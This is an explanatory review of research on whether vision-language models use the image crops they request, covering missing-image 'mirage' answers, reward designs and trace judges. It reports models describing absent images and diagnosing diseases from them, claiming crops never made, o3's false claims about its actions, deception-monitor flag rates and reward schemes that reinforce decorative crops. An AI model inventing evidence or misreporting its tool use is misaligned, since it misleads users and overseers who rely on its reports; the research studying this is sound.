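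Their test set, Phantom-0, contains questions from 20 categories of medicine, science, technology and everyday vision, each written as if a picture accompanied it. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When prompts included extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

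GPT-5 appears in both studies, but the 9% and 60% figures don't contradict each other, because the questions, prompts and exact model versions differ and the 60% is an average over many models. The difference suggests that honest reporting of missing charts may not carry over to other missing pictures.

The invented details can be as specific as number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying the images, repeating each request with 200 random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases combined were more frequent. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photograph fails to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis with no sign that anything went wrong.

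Asadi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy survives without pictures. Their mirage score is

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Without images, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks, three general and three medical or biological. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. Lucky guesses can inflate these percentages, which are called mirage scores. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%.

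Random guessing can't explain another of their results. They trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and tested it on held-out questions from the same benchmark. It beat every large multimodal model they compared it with, and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A model that can't process images can evidently give right answers and convincing visual explanations, provided the questions follow patterns it has learned.

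A reader therefore cannot take fluency or detail in a trace as a sign that the model consulted its picture. Asadi and colleagues report that the descriptions written without pictures did not differ noticeably from those written with them. The models seldom mentioned the cues they had presumably used, and instead described a picture that would support their answer.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation based on the training objective. Let L* be the lowest loss that any model can reach on the training data, and let L_text be the lowest loss of a model that ignores the pictures and predicts the answer from the question alone. If

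L_text − L* ≤ ε

for some small ε, then training gives a model hardly any reason to use the pictures. More data of the same kind won't change that. Faced with a missing picture, such a model in effect fills the gap with the pictures that usually accompany the question. Pictures tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy, which would account for the alarming diagnoses.

This hypothesis offers a reason why mirages are easy to learn, but it doesn't show that any particular model ignores its images. Part of it assumes that training never includes missing or mismatched images. OpenAI did include missing images when training GPT-5, and the model's low rate of mirages on missing charts is what we would expect if the hypothesis were right.

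### Crops misdescribed and crops never made

Even when a trace includes the cropped images, the report of what they show may be false. In the opening figure of the paper by Hou and colleagues, a visual agent reaches the correct answer after cropping the wrong region (a failure of relevance) and giving a false analysis of the crop (a failure of report accuracy).

An agent's description of a crop may be true of the full photograph even when the crop does not show what is described. The agent has the full picture in its context, so it can take the colour of a jacket from there and attribute it to a crop that shows a lamp post. The user then gets the right colour but is misled about where the agent found it. Similarly, when DeepEyes received noise in place of a crop, it described the smooth texture of a glove.

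Even accurate traces can contain statements that the crop doesn't support. One trace that Hou and colleagues list as faithful concerns the colour of slippers on a boat. Before cropping, the model writes that the slippers are near the centre of the boat. It then crops a strip of 200 by 100 pixels from a photograph 2,251 pixels wide, and writes that the slippers are blue and clearly visible near the centre of the boat. The colour could come from the crop, but the position almost certainly comes from the full photograph or the model's earlier sentence, because such a small strip is unlikely to show where the centre of the boat is.

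Thyme seldom calls a tool. Hou and colleagues inspected its runs by hand and found that it often reasoned purely in text while implicitly assuming a cropped image that it had never made. They don't count the runs in which this happened. This kind of false report is the easiest to catch, because anyone with a log of tool calls can check it without interpreting an image. OpenAI reports that o3, similarly, sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken.

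A model can also plan one crop and request another. Before the first crop in Hou and colleagues' trace about the person and the recycling bin, the model writes that the person stands roughly centre-right, that the bin is further to the right, and that it will crop the area around both. The box it requests runs from pixel 1,500 to pixel 4,000 across a photograph 7,680 pixels wide, so it leaves out nearly all of the right half, where the model had placed the bin.

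The next statement in that trace is an admission that the crop focused too closely on the person and missed the bin. If so, the person is within the box, and the earlier description of the person as centre-right was probably wrong, because only the last 160 pixels of the box lie to the right of the photograph's middle. The coordinates and the model's two statements are enough to reveal this conflict without seeing the photograph.

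Their other unfaithful example contains a similar admission. The question is whether a mailbox is to the left or right of a woman. Before cropping anything, the model writes that the mailbox is near the wall to her right and that it will crop the region around both. It then reports that the crop shows only the woman's face and the wall, with no mailbox. After a second, larger crop, it writes that the mailbox is clearly visible on her right and answers "right". This matches its initial claim, so the trace doesn't show whether the second crop informed the answer or was only cited to support it.

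These admissions show that some reports are accurate, even in traces that their publishers call unfaithful. When it received a black image, Qwen3-VL-8B likewise reported that its crop had failed to display, and Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models often rejected random crops and made another request. Printed traces are chosen to illustrate a point, so they can't show how common false or candid reports are. Hou and colleagues audited only the crops, so their audit can't supply a rate either.

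### Misperception, invention or deception

To establish misperception, a researcher needs to know what the picture shows and whether the model registered it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) helps with the first by providing pairs of pictures with planted differences, either one or between two and five per pair. For each difference, an object changes colour, disappears or moves. The pairs have three levels of difficulty.

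Planting differences between pictures makes it easier to separate two faults that can lead to the same wrong answer. A model may fail to perceive that a cup has moved and then reason correctly from what it perceived, which is a fault of vision. Or it may list the moved cup when describing the pictures but later reason as though the cup had stayed put, so that its reasoning contradicts its description. A reader without the pictures can catch only the second fault, because the first leaves the trace consistent with itself.

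VisualSwap supports the limited conclusion that most of the models' errors were not due to an inability to see the detail, since the models could read picture B correctly when they saw it without the old reasoning. It does not establish whether they misread the picture or never consulted it. The repeated mistakes suggest that they relied on the old text. Of the 80 questions that Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking got wrong both on the first picture and after the swap, it made the same error on 72.

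Invention is the best established of the three. A model that describes an absent chart can't have misread it, and a description of fabric texture in a square of random noise has no basis in that square. The evidence for invention is weaker with an ordinary crop, because the model could have based the same description on the full photograph.

Deception is harder to show, and it depends on the definition. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. By that definition, a statement about what "the chart shows" is deceptive if there was no chart, whatever the cause. In everyday use, deceiving someone requires knowing that the statement is false, and how often a model answers questions about missing charts doesn't show whether it knew its answers were false.

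Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was markedly lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when the prompt simply implied that there was an image. They infer that the model reasons differently in the two cases, since a model that had recognised the missing image all along and been bluffing might be expected to do just as well when openly guessing. But an instruction to guess may also make a model more cautious or less thorough, so the drop can't show whether GPT-5.1 had recognised that the image was missing when the prompt implied there was one.

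If a model's private reasoning acknowledged that the picture was missing and its reply described the picture anyway, that would be better evidence of deception. OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning for deception in real use, including lies about which tools ran and what they returned. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's, and OpenAI estimated that 81% of the flags were correct. These figures combine many kinds of deception, some of them minor. For the missing-chart test, the cards don't report how many answers followed reasoning that acknowledged the chart was missing, so readers can't separate deception from invention.

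## Training models to use the crops they request

Most of the open models in these audits learned to crop by reinforcement learning, and the leading explanation for their empty crops is that the reward does not depend on what a crop shows. It scores the final answer, and some developers add a bonus for calling a tool. Several groups have changed the reward to fix this. Their models choose much better regions to crop, but it is less clear that the answers now depend on the crops.

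### Two traces with the same reward

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and another 0.5 if it cropped the image before answering correctly, which is roughly how DeepEyes was trained. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. It then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. Here are four attempts at the question about the sign above the blue door.

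| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Crops the sign, reads LOCKS, answers LOCKS | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Crops a brick wall, writes that the sign reads LOCKS, answers LOCKS | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Makes no crop, answers LOCKS | 1.0 | 0 |
| Crops the sign, misreads it, answers SOCKS | 0 | −1.0 |

The first two traces receive the same reward, so training reinforces the crop of the wall as strongly as the crop of the sign. It also discourages the last trace, including its correctly placed crop.

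Over many attempts, this reward can still favour useful crops if they lead to right answers more often. On a hard question, useful crops might succeed 90% of the time and decorative ones 60%, for average rewards of 1.35 and 0.90. If the sign is easy to read in the photograph, both might succeed 98% of the time, so their average rewards would be equal. Outcome-only reward should therefore work better on questions that need a crop. Mini-o3 fits this pattern. Its developers trained it on long visual searches with an outcome-only reward, and it depends on its crops far more than DeepEyes does.

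Wang and colleagues offer the reward explanation as a hypothesis, because their audit covered only finished models. They say testing it would require training runs that use the same data and base model and differ only in the reward, the model's access to tools during training, or how credit is assigned to individual steps.

In September 2026, a month after that audit, Peng and colleagues published an experiment that varied the reward. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,960 example traces from Mini-o3's training data, then trained copies of it with different rewards on the same 16,000 questions. They call a crop spurious unless it makes the right answer noticeably more probable than it is both when the model answers at once and when it receives random crops instead. On V\*, 88.2% of the crop calls were spurious after fine-tuning alone, and 82.1% were after reinforcement learning with an outcome-only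 reward. In this experiment, the problem existed before reinforcement learning, and the outcome-only reward mostly failed to remove it.

### Rewarding crops that are enough to answer from

Liu and colleagues reward a crop when another model can answer the question from it. They call the method sufficient-component cause model learning, after the idea in epidemiology that a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together produce a disease.

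1. The model makes eight attempts at a question, with at most six crops in each.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the question, the crops from one attempt and their coordinates, but not the photograph or the reasoning. It answers or says that it doesn't know. The sufficiency reward r_s is 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise.
3. The minimality reward r_m is the average number of image tokens that the crops add across the eight attempts, divided by the number in this attempt, with a ceiling of 2.
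4. The total reward combines these with the usual rewards for a right answer and correct format:

R = r_acc + r_format + 0.5 × r_s × r_m.

If the attempts add 400 image tokens on average, a sufficient crop that adds 200 gets a bonus of 1 point, and one that adds 800 gets 0.25. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, an insufficient crop gets no bonus, no matter how small it is. The crop of the brick wall would get no bonus unless the larger model guessed LOCKS.

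The model can earn the bonus even when its own answer is wrong. With the usual 1 point for a right answer, a small but sufficient crop followed by a wrong answer can earn as much as a useless crop followed by a right one. The bonus therefore rewards the model for finding the evidence but not for using it.

To see what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model with four rewards. GPT-4o judged the crops on V\*.

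| Reward | Relevance (%) | Sufficiency (%) | Total crop area (% of photograph) | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer and format | 20.0 | 28.8 | 14.9 | 1.4 |
| Pixel Reasoner's reward, with a bonus for cropping | 3.7 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Sufficiency without minimality | 25.7 | 58.1 | 199.2 | 2.0 |
| Sufficiency and minimality | 61.3 | 75.9 | 4.3 | 1.0 |

The second row is good evidence for the reward explanation, because the crops were much less informative when the reward included a bonus for cropping than when it covered only the answer and format.

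The model in the third row was trained without the minimality term. It learned to select the entire photograph as its crop, twice per question, which earned high sufficiency rewards during training. GPT-4o could answer only 58.1% of the questions from these crops, although they contained everything in the photograph. The sufficiency score therefore depends on the judge's visual ability as well as the content of the crop.

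The next table compares the full method with the two existing models on V\*. The last two rows give results under the earlier interventions, which use crops from elsewhere in the photograph or put one false statement in the text.

| Measure | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.0 | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Relevance, judged by GPT-4o (%) | 50.0 | 26.2 | 61.3 |
| Relevance, judged by people (%) | 53.6 | 37.2 | 69.6 |
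| Sufficiency, judged by GPT-4o (%) | 59.4 | 41.0 | 75.9 |
| Sufficiency, judged by people (%) | 56.5 | 43.7 | 71.7 |
| Change in accuracy with swapped crops (points) | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.7 |
| Change in accuracy with a false statement (points) | −13.1 | −8.2 | −17.8 |

Pixel Reasoner is the fairer comparison because the new model shares most of its training pipeline. Relevance and sufficiency resemble the training reward, so we should expect them to rise. But the human labels, and similar results with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, make it unlikely that the model merely learned the quirks of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, GPT-4o rated the new model's crops about as relevant as those of DeepEyes (37.5% against 38.1%), while people who labelled a sample rated them clearly more relevant (50.5% against 39.0%). The new model was less accurate than DeepEyes on this benchmark (72.5% against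 76.3%).

### Scoring each crop without reading the reasoning

Hou and colleagues trained a model called CodeV, which writes code to crop and process images. Their method, Tool-Aware Policy Optimization, gives a separate score to every tool output. The total reward for a trace is

R = λ_acc × r_acc + λ_tool × r_tool,

where r_acc scores the answer and r_tool is the average score of the tool outputs. The weight λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc, so the answer still matters most.

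The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the question and the returned image but not the model's code or reasoning. Early experiments had shown that judging the code and reasoning was unreliable and expensive. Hiding them also prevents a model from raising its score by describing a bad crop persuasively. According to the printed instructions, the judge gives a score of 1 if the image clearly contains at least one object mentioned in the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match.

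A score of 0.25 for an irrelevant crop is surprisingly high, because a right answer can still earn more with a useless crop than with none. With weights of, say, 1 for the answer and 0.5 for the crop, and a missing tool score counted as zero, a right answer earns 1.5 with a crop of the sign, 1.125 with a crop of the brick wall, and 1 with no crop. Averaging the crop scores may also discourage a sensible search in several steps, since a search that crops the pavement first and then finds the sign averages 0.625.

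The formula has no term for crop size. To prevent crops that take in most of the photograph, Hou and colleagues first fine-tune the model on 333,000 examples in which large, uninformative crops are rare. They also intend the judge to give low scores to crops in which the target is small or barely visible, although the printed instructions don't mention size. Obvious misuse, such as code that reads and saves an image as a scratchpad, gets a negative score. In the trace about the recycling bin, the finished model still made a crop that covered 73% of the photograph.

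The table gives accuracy after each kind of training, in percent. The last three rows start from the same fine-tuned model.

| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 76.4 | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 82.7 | 74.9 | 68.8 |
| Full method, with GPT-5-nano as judge | 84.3 | 74.8 | 71.1 |
| Full method, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judge | 84.8 | 76.1 | 71.2 |

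Reinforcement learning with either reward produced most of the improvement. Scoring the tool outputs added 2.1 points on V\*, or four questions, over the accuracy-only reward. The accuracy-only model eventually drifted towards reasoning in text alone, so an outcome-only reward can also lead a model to stop requesting crops, rather than request crops it doesn't use.

CodeV answered correctly with at least one relevant crop on 68.0% of V\* questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes, the best of the three rivals. On HR-Bench 4K the figures were 33.5% and 24.7%. On the 8K version CodeV reached only 13.3%, against 7.6% for Pixel Reasoner. GPT-4o made these judgements by nearly the same standard as the training reward, which also depends on whether the crop shows any object mentioned in the question. Hou and colleagues give no such figures for the accuracy-only model, so it is unknown how much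 of the improvement came from the new reward.

### Whether the answers follow the better crops

Neither reward penalizes ignoring a crop, so tampering with the crops is a more independent test. For the model trained by Liu and colleagues, swapping the crops lowered accuracy on V\* by 3.7 points (p = 0.0156). If they used the exact binomial form of their test, seven right answers became wrong and no wrong answer became right. Noise and masking lowered accuracy slightly less, and neither drop was statistically significant. On HR-Bench 4K, swapping the crops lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while noise raised it by 1.0.

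A single false statement in the text lowered this model's V\* score by 17.8 points, more than twice the drop for Pixel Reasoner. The new model may rely more on its text. It may also transcribe its crops more accurately, so that their content still reaches the answer through the text when the crops are swapped. The test can't distinguish these explanations, and it gives direct evidence of dependence on the crops for only a handful of answers.

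CodeV's test let the model write new text after each altered crop. Its reasoning changed on 79% to 90% of V\* questions, depending on the type of tampering, and its later tool calls changed on 24% to 51%. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tool outputs. That is plausible for the reasoning, although they don't report how often it changes on a rerun with the real crops. The answer changed on only 15 to 18 of the 191 questions (8% to 10%), compared with 9 to 11 questions for DeepEyes. They observed that CodeV often switched to reasoning in text or answering directly, and so still reached the same answer.

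CodeV answered about 130 of the 191 questions correctly with a relevant crop. Even if all the answers that changed when the crop's content was removed were among these, at least 112 would have stayed the same. So despite better cropping, it remains unclear whether most answers relied on the crop, because the model can still produce them through the direct path.

An outside measurement gave similar results. Peng and colleagues found that 52.4% of CodeV's calls on V\* were spurious, far below DeepEyes's 87.4% but above the 40.7% for Mini-o3, which was trained without any reward for relevant crops. The comparison is rough because the models' training data differ. The two groups also seem to have run CodeV differently, since Peng and colleagues counted 0.43 calls per question on HR-Bench 4K, where Hou and colleagues report that most traces contained one or two.

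They also examined which calls each kind of reward would credit. On V\*, 11.8% of their fine-tuned model's calls were both needed and used. The share was 12.8% among calls that an outcome-only reward credits and 21.0% among calls that a judge like CodeV's credits. A judge that looks at the crop is therefore an improvement, but about four fifths of the calls it credits were still not both needed and used.

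### Paying for crops that were needed and used

Peng and colleagues based their reward, CounterCredit, on these comparisons. In the earlier example of the sign, the probability of the right answer was 0.55 before the call, 0.88 after the real crop and 0.72 after a random crop. The real crop therefore beat answering at once by 0.33 and a random crop by 0.16. The smaller margin, 0.16, determines the credit. A crop of the brick wall might also raise the probability to 0.72, because the call itself helps a little, but it would do no better than a random crop and so earn no credit.

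If the final answer is right, calls that pass both tests add a bonus of up to 0.7 points per trace. Every other call subtracts 0.05. With at most six calls, a right answer scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0. The model therefore can't raise its score by sacrificing correct answers to make better calls.

All rows in this table after the first start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same questions and training budget.

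| Reward | Accuracy on V\* (%) | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks (%) | Calls per V\* question | Spurious calls on V\* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 71.7 | 65.0 | 2.68 | 88.2 |
| Outcome only | 80.1 | 68.9 | 1.84 | 82.1 |
| Credit when calling turns a wrong answer right | 85.1 | 71.6 | 2.45 | 62.9 |
| Crop must beat random crops | 82.2 | 69.4 | 1.46 | 71.3 |
| Crop must beat answering at once | 84.3 | 71.3 | 1.65 | 65.0 |
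| Both tests (CounterCredit) | 89.5 | 76.1 | 1.78 | 31.4 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that the reward matters. Outcome-only training and CounterCredit led to almost the same number of calls, but with CounterCredit far fewer were spurious, and accuracy on V\* was 9.4 points higher. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, the last column uses the same two comparisons as the reward, so part of the drop in spurious calls comes from training the model on the measure itself. The accuracy gain does not have this problem.

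They also ran a check based on answers instead of probabilities. They stopped each V\* run at its first call and had the model answer immediately after the real crop or a random one.

| Model | Real crop compared with answering at once (points) | Real crop compared with a random crop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Outcome only | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| CounterCredit | +6.8 | +11.0 |

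The real crop now clearly improves the answers. The two columns also imply that a random crop made the CounterCredit model 4.2 points less accurate than answering immediately, a somewhat larger loss than for the other two models. A bad crop does more harm to a model that has learned to use its crops. CounterCredit's advantage over outcome-only training was largest, at 15.8 points, on the third of questions with the smallest targets, where a crop should matter most.

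The method needs a known correct answer and a suitable substitute for each observation, as the audits of single crops do, so for now it covers only cropping. The reward comparisons use one training run per reward, all on the same base model, although three runs of CounterCredit gave similar accuracy.

### Hiding the evidence during training

Another way to stop a model from answering without evidence is to remove the evidence and penalise the answer. For *DeFacto*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 images in three forms. In the original image, the model must find the relevant regions and answer. When a mask covers those regions, it must answer "unknown". When a mask covers only irrelevant regions, it must still answer, so that it doesn't learn to say "unknown" whenever it sees a mask. The model writes the coordinates of the regions it relies on, then its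 reasoning and answer, but it doesn't receive crops.

The reward is the sum of scores for the answer, the format and the overlap between the model's boxes and the relevant regions. When the evidence is masked, the model loses points for any definite answer. It loses more for a correct answer than for a wrong one, because a correct answer without the evidence suggests that the model used a shortcut, such as guessing from the kind of scene.

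On a test set of 1,500 questions, the trained model reached 60.8% accuracy, compared with 52.5% for the base model and 56.8% for reinforcement learning without the penalties and the reward for boxes. When the researchers masked the evidence, the trained model declined to answer 64.1% of the time, compared with 33.1% for DeepEyes. When they replaced the whole image, the figures were 61.4% and 40.3%.

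Xu and colleagues say this confirms that correct answers depend on the visual evidence. The result shows an improvement, but the masking test closely resembles the training, and the model still gave a definite answer more than a third of the time. When the image was replaced, the model still answered 39% of the questions about the original. The test also measures dependence on the input photograph, so a model that uses crops could pass by checking that the evidence is somewhere in the photograph, even if it then ignored every crop.

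### Crops that nobody needed

Rewarding a model for good crops can encourage it to crop even when it could answer without doing so. The model that Liu and colleagues trained makes one crop per question on V\*, although its base model answers about three quarters of those questions correctly without crops. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to visual rationale learning, the method of *From Illusion to Intention* (2025). This method treats each visual action as a core reasoning step instead of an optional tool, and rewards actions that match a reference rationale. *From Illusion to Intention* reports state-of-the-art results on perception, hallucination and reasoning benchmarks, but its trained model averages about one visual action per example, even though many of the examples need none.

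Hou and colleagues deal with this by keeping the tool reward near zero on tasks that don't require visual search, such as some counting problems, and deducting points only for clear errors, such as invalid coordinates or repeated crops that change nothing. Because the tool reward depends on the type of task, it can't distinguish a V\* question that needs a crop from one that doesn't.

*Look Where It Matters* (2026) labels each training question by whether a low-resolution image is enough to answer it. The model is penalized if it fails to request a crop when it needs one. Every request also carries a smaller penalty that grows with the crop's area. This smaller penalty does not depend on the crop's location, so only the reward for the answer trains the model to choose the right region.

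The CounterCredit experiments show why a penalty for calling is not enough by itself. With the penalty but no bonus, the model made 1.35 calls per question on V\*, and 62.2% of them were spurious. With the bonus but no penalty, it made 2.70 calls per question, and 48.7% were spurious. The penalty mainly reduces the number of calls, while the bonus helps the model choose which calls to make. Even with both, nearly a third of the calls were spurious.

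Sufficient-component learning, Tool-Aware Policy Optimization, DeFacto and CounterCredit also give almost no reward for report accuracy. A model could crop the sign, depend on it for the answer and still describe its black letters as gold without losing any points. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), which rewards crops for overlapping an annotated target, comes closer by adding a critic that checks whether the reasoning is consistent with the model's actions. But that critic receives neither the images nor the annotations, so it would accept a false description that the model repeated consistently. Training for report accuracy would require a judge that compares each statement about a crop with the crop itself. Such a judge would need access to the reasoning, which Hou and colleagues chose to hide from theirs.

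## What a reader or monitor can conclude from a trace

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (*Journey Before Destination*, 2025) built a three-step judge that compares the statements in a trace with the picture. They use it to check finished traces, not as a training reward. The models they test reason in text about a single picture without cropping it, so the judge measures report accuracy against the whole picture.

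1. The judge, a large vision-language model, writes a detailed description of the picture.
2. It splits the trace into steps and labels each one as perception (a statement about what the picture shows) or reasoning (an inference from earlier statements).
3. It labels each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the picture.

The unfaithful perception rate is the number of unfaithful perception steps divided by the number of perception steps.

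Two of the researchers labelled 300 traces by hand for comparison. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation with their labels of 0.93 for perception steps and 0.69 for unfaithful steps, where 1 is perfect agreement. For unfaithful steps, the correlation ranged from 0.56 on school science questions to 0.82 on university-level ones. These correlations compare only the number of steps flagged in each trace, so a judge that flagged one true statement and missed one false one would appear to agree fully with the humans.

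### Correcting false descriptions

Uppaal and colleagues also use a judge to repair traces as the model writes them. A detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looks for the first unfaithful perception step. The model gets up to three attempts to rewrite that step, then continues from the corrected text. Claude 4 Sonnet then scores the result. The table gives percentages for four models, each with seven billion parameters.

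| Model | Benchmark | Unfaithful perception rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 |

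The rates fall sharply, but one Claude model chose the steps to rewrite and another scored the outcome, so the rates don't include errors that both models missed. The method also left 2,217 of the 5,532 flagged steps (40%) still failing after three attempts.

More faithful descriptions did not reliably bring better answers, and a trace with no flagged statements can easily end in a wrong one. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B served as the detector for ThinkLite-VL on MMVP, the unfaithful rate fell to 2.1%, almost as low as with Claude, but accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%. Even before any correction, when accuracy was only 35%, the judge had rated more than 90% of the model's perception steps on this benchmark faithful.

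Anyone who audits a corrected trace also needs the original, because the corrected one no longer shows what the model first wrote.

### How often judges miss a faulty step

Crop traces are harder to judge. In *What, Whether and How?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,206 of them from models such as DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. Human annotators labelled 52.8% of the 12,714 steps correct, 41.2% incorrect and 6.0% neutral. Zhou and colleagues then used twelve vision-language models as process reward models, which score each step of a trace instead of only its final answer.

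The table shows, for some of the judges, the percentage of errors each one caught for three types of error. A tool error is a failure to use the tools properly to find or examine something. An inconsistency is a correct answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning before it. The last column is the F1 score, which combines the share of faulty steps caught with the share of flags that were right.

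| Judge | Tool errors | Wrong attributes | Inconsistencies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 52.9 | 79.3 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2 | 61.8 | 51.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 20.4 | 37.3 | 41.7 | 32.8 |
| Ovis2-34B | 57.5 | 56.4 | 68.3 | 45.7 |
| People | 82.3 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 80.1 |

GPT-4o caught about four in five of the inconsistencies, which a careful reader can often find in the text alone, but fewer than one in twenty of the tool errors. It had an easier task in the relevance audits of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, where it was asked directly about the crops, so its failure rate on tool errors doesn't apply to those audits.

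A judge that approved every step would be right 52.8% of the time, and one that flagged every step would have an F1 score of about 58%. All twelve models had lower overall accuracy and F1 scores than these.

Most of the judges are also too lenient. In a separate comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified 78.9% of correct samples but only 38.8% of incorrect ones. If those rates hold for the non-neutral steps in this benchmark, about 38% of the steps it approves are faulty, compared with 44% of all such steps, so its approval is very weak evidence that a step is sound. These figures are rough because they are inconsistent with the 36.8% overall accuracy that Zhou and colleagues report for the same judge.

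A weak judge can still help choose between candidate steps. When judges picked the best of eight next steps throughout a run, most of the cropping models became 1% to 8% more accurate, though Pixel Reasoner hardly improved. The judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be considerably better judges.

### A dosage label

However good the judge, comparing a trace with its pictures can establish only relevance or report accuracy, not dependence.

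Suppose a carer photographs a shelf of medicine bottles and asks how many milligrams each tablet in the white bottle contains. The label reads 2.5 mg. The model crops that label, describes it and answers.

| | The answer depends on the crop | The answer does not depend on the crop |
|---|---|---|
| **The description is true** | The model reads 2.5 mg and answers 2.5 mg. If the crop had read 5 mg, it would have answered 5 mg. The carer can trust the reading and the trace's account of where it came from. | The model writes 2.5 mg and answers 2.5 mg, but it would have answered this whatever the crop showed, perhaps because tablets of this drug usually contain 2.5 mg. The carer can trust this reading after checking it, but not the model's reading of a less usual label. |
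| **The description is false** | The model misreads the label as 25 mg and answers 25 mg. The carer can't trust the answer, but the crop exposes the mistake, and a sharper crop might prevent it. | The model has already settled on 25 mg and writes that the crop confirms it. The crop exposes this mistake too, but a sharper crop would not prevent it. |

The carer can tell from the crop which row applies (whether the crop shows the evidence) but not which column (whether the model used it). The row is enough for this one dose, because if she can read 2.5 mg in a crop of the right bottle, it doesn't matter how the model reached its answer. A pharmacy that wants the model to read thousands of labels unchecked also needs to know the column, because a model that ignores its crops will fail when the label shows a different strength from the usual one.

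The reader also has to check that the crop shows the right bottle, because an accurate reading of the wrong one doesn't support the answer. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives a similar example, in which correctly observing that the woman's umbrella is red does not support "red" as the colour of the boy's. In the paper's main experiment, the researchers changed the question and the relevant evidence together so that the evidence supported a different answer, then measured how much of the evidence's original effect reached that answer. On a scale where 1 means all of it, an ordinary way of combining the evidence scored 0.51 and their own method scored 0.65. Evidence can therefore influence a model without its full effect reaching the answer it supports.

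A false description can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the crop has no influence. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) gave ten open models questions they could otherwise answer, but started their reasoning with a false statement about the picture, such as the wrong colour for a cap. On natural scenes, the models gave the right answer 50% of the time on average and the answer that matched the false statement 46% of the time. With a neutral opening sentence, they were right 94% of the time. The rate of right answers after a false statement ranged from 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84% for Gemma-4-26B. The average rose to 86% when a passage of text replaced the picture.

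The models that adopted the false statement almost never questioned it while reasoning. The researchers planted these statements, so the results don't show how often a model's own misreading of a crop has the same effect. The results are still a good reason not to dismiss a false description as an error that affects only the commentary, because the model may go on to rely on it.

### Who can run which test

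A test of dependence needs control over what the model receives, and the people who rely on a trace often don't have it.

| Party | What it has | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| A user | The photograph, the answer and whatever part of the trace the product displays | Relevance and report accuracy, one trace at a time |
| An auditor with logs | Many traces with their coordinates and returned images | The same at scale, and whether each claimed crop took place |
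| A developer who runs the crop tool | Control over every returned image | Dependence and utility, by replacing or withholding crops |
| A researcher with an open model | The model's weights and probabilities, and control over its text | All of these, and the effect of each crop on the model's confidence |
| The provider of a closed model | The same access to its own model, and its full reasoning | All of these, on the system that people actually use |

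The third row matters most for closed models. *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025) provides a crop tool for Anthropic's models that runs in the developer's own program. Claude sends coordinates, and the program returns an enlarged crop of that region. A developer could change a few lines of code to return a black image, a different region or a doctored label, while keeping the accompanying text the same. *VisualNeedle* did this with other closed models.

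Such a test is affordable. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost about $0.95 per question with the tool on a set of difficult charts. At that price, running 200 questions once with real crops and once with substitutes would cost about $380, or more if the substitutes led the model to request more crops. Repeating the run with real crops would show how many answers change by chance.

Tools that run on a provider's servers are harder to test. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* lets GPT-6 Astra crop, zoom and rotate images with Python in a container that OpenAI runs. Developers can upload files to the container and download files created there, but the documentation describes no way to replace a crop before the model receives it. They could give the model their own crop tool, but it might use that tool differently from the built-in one.

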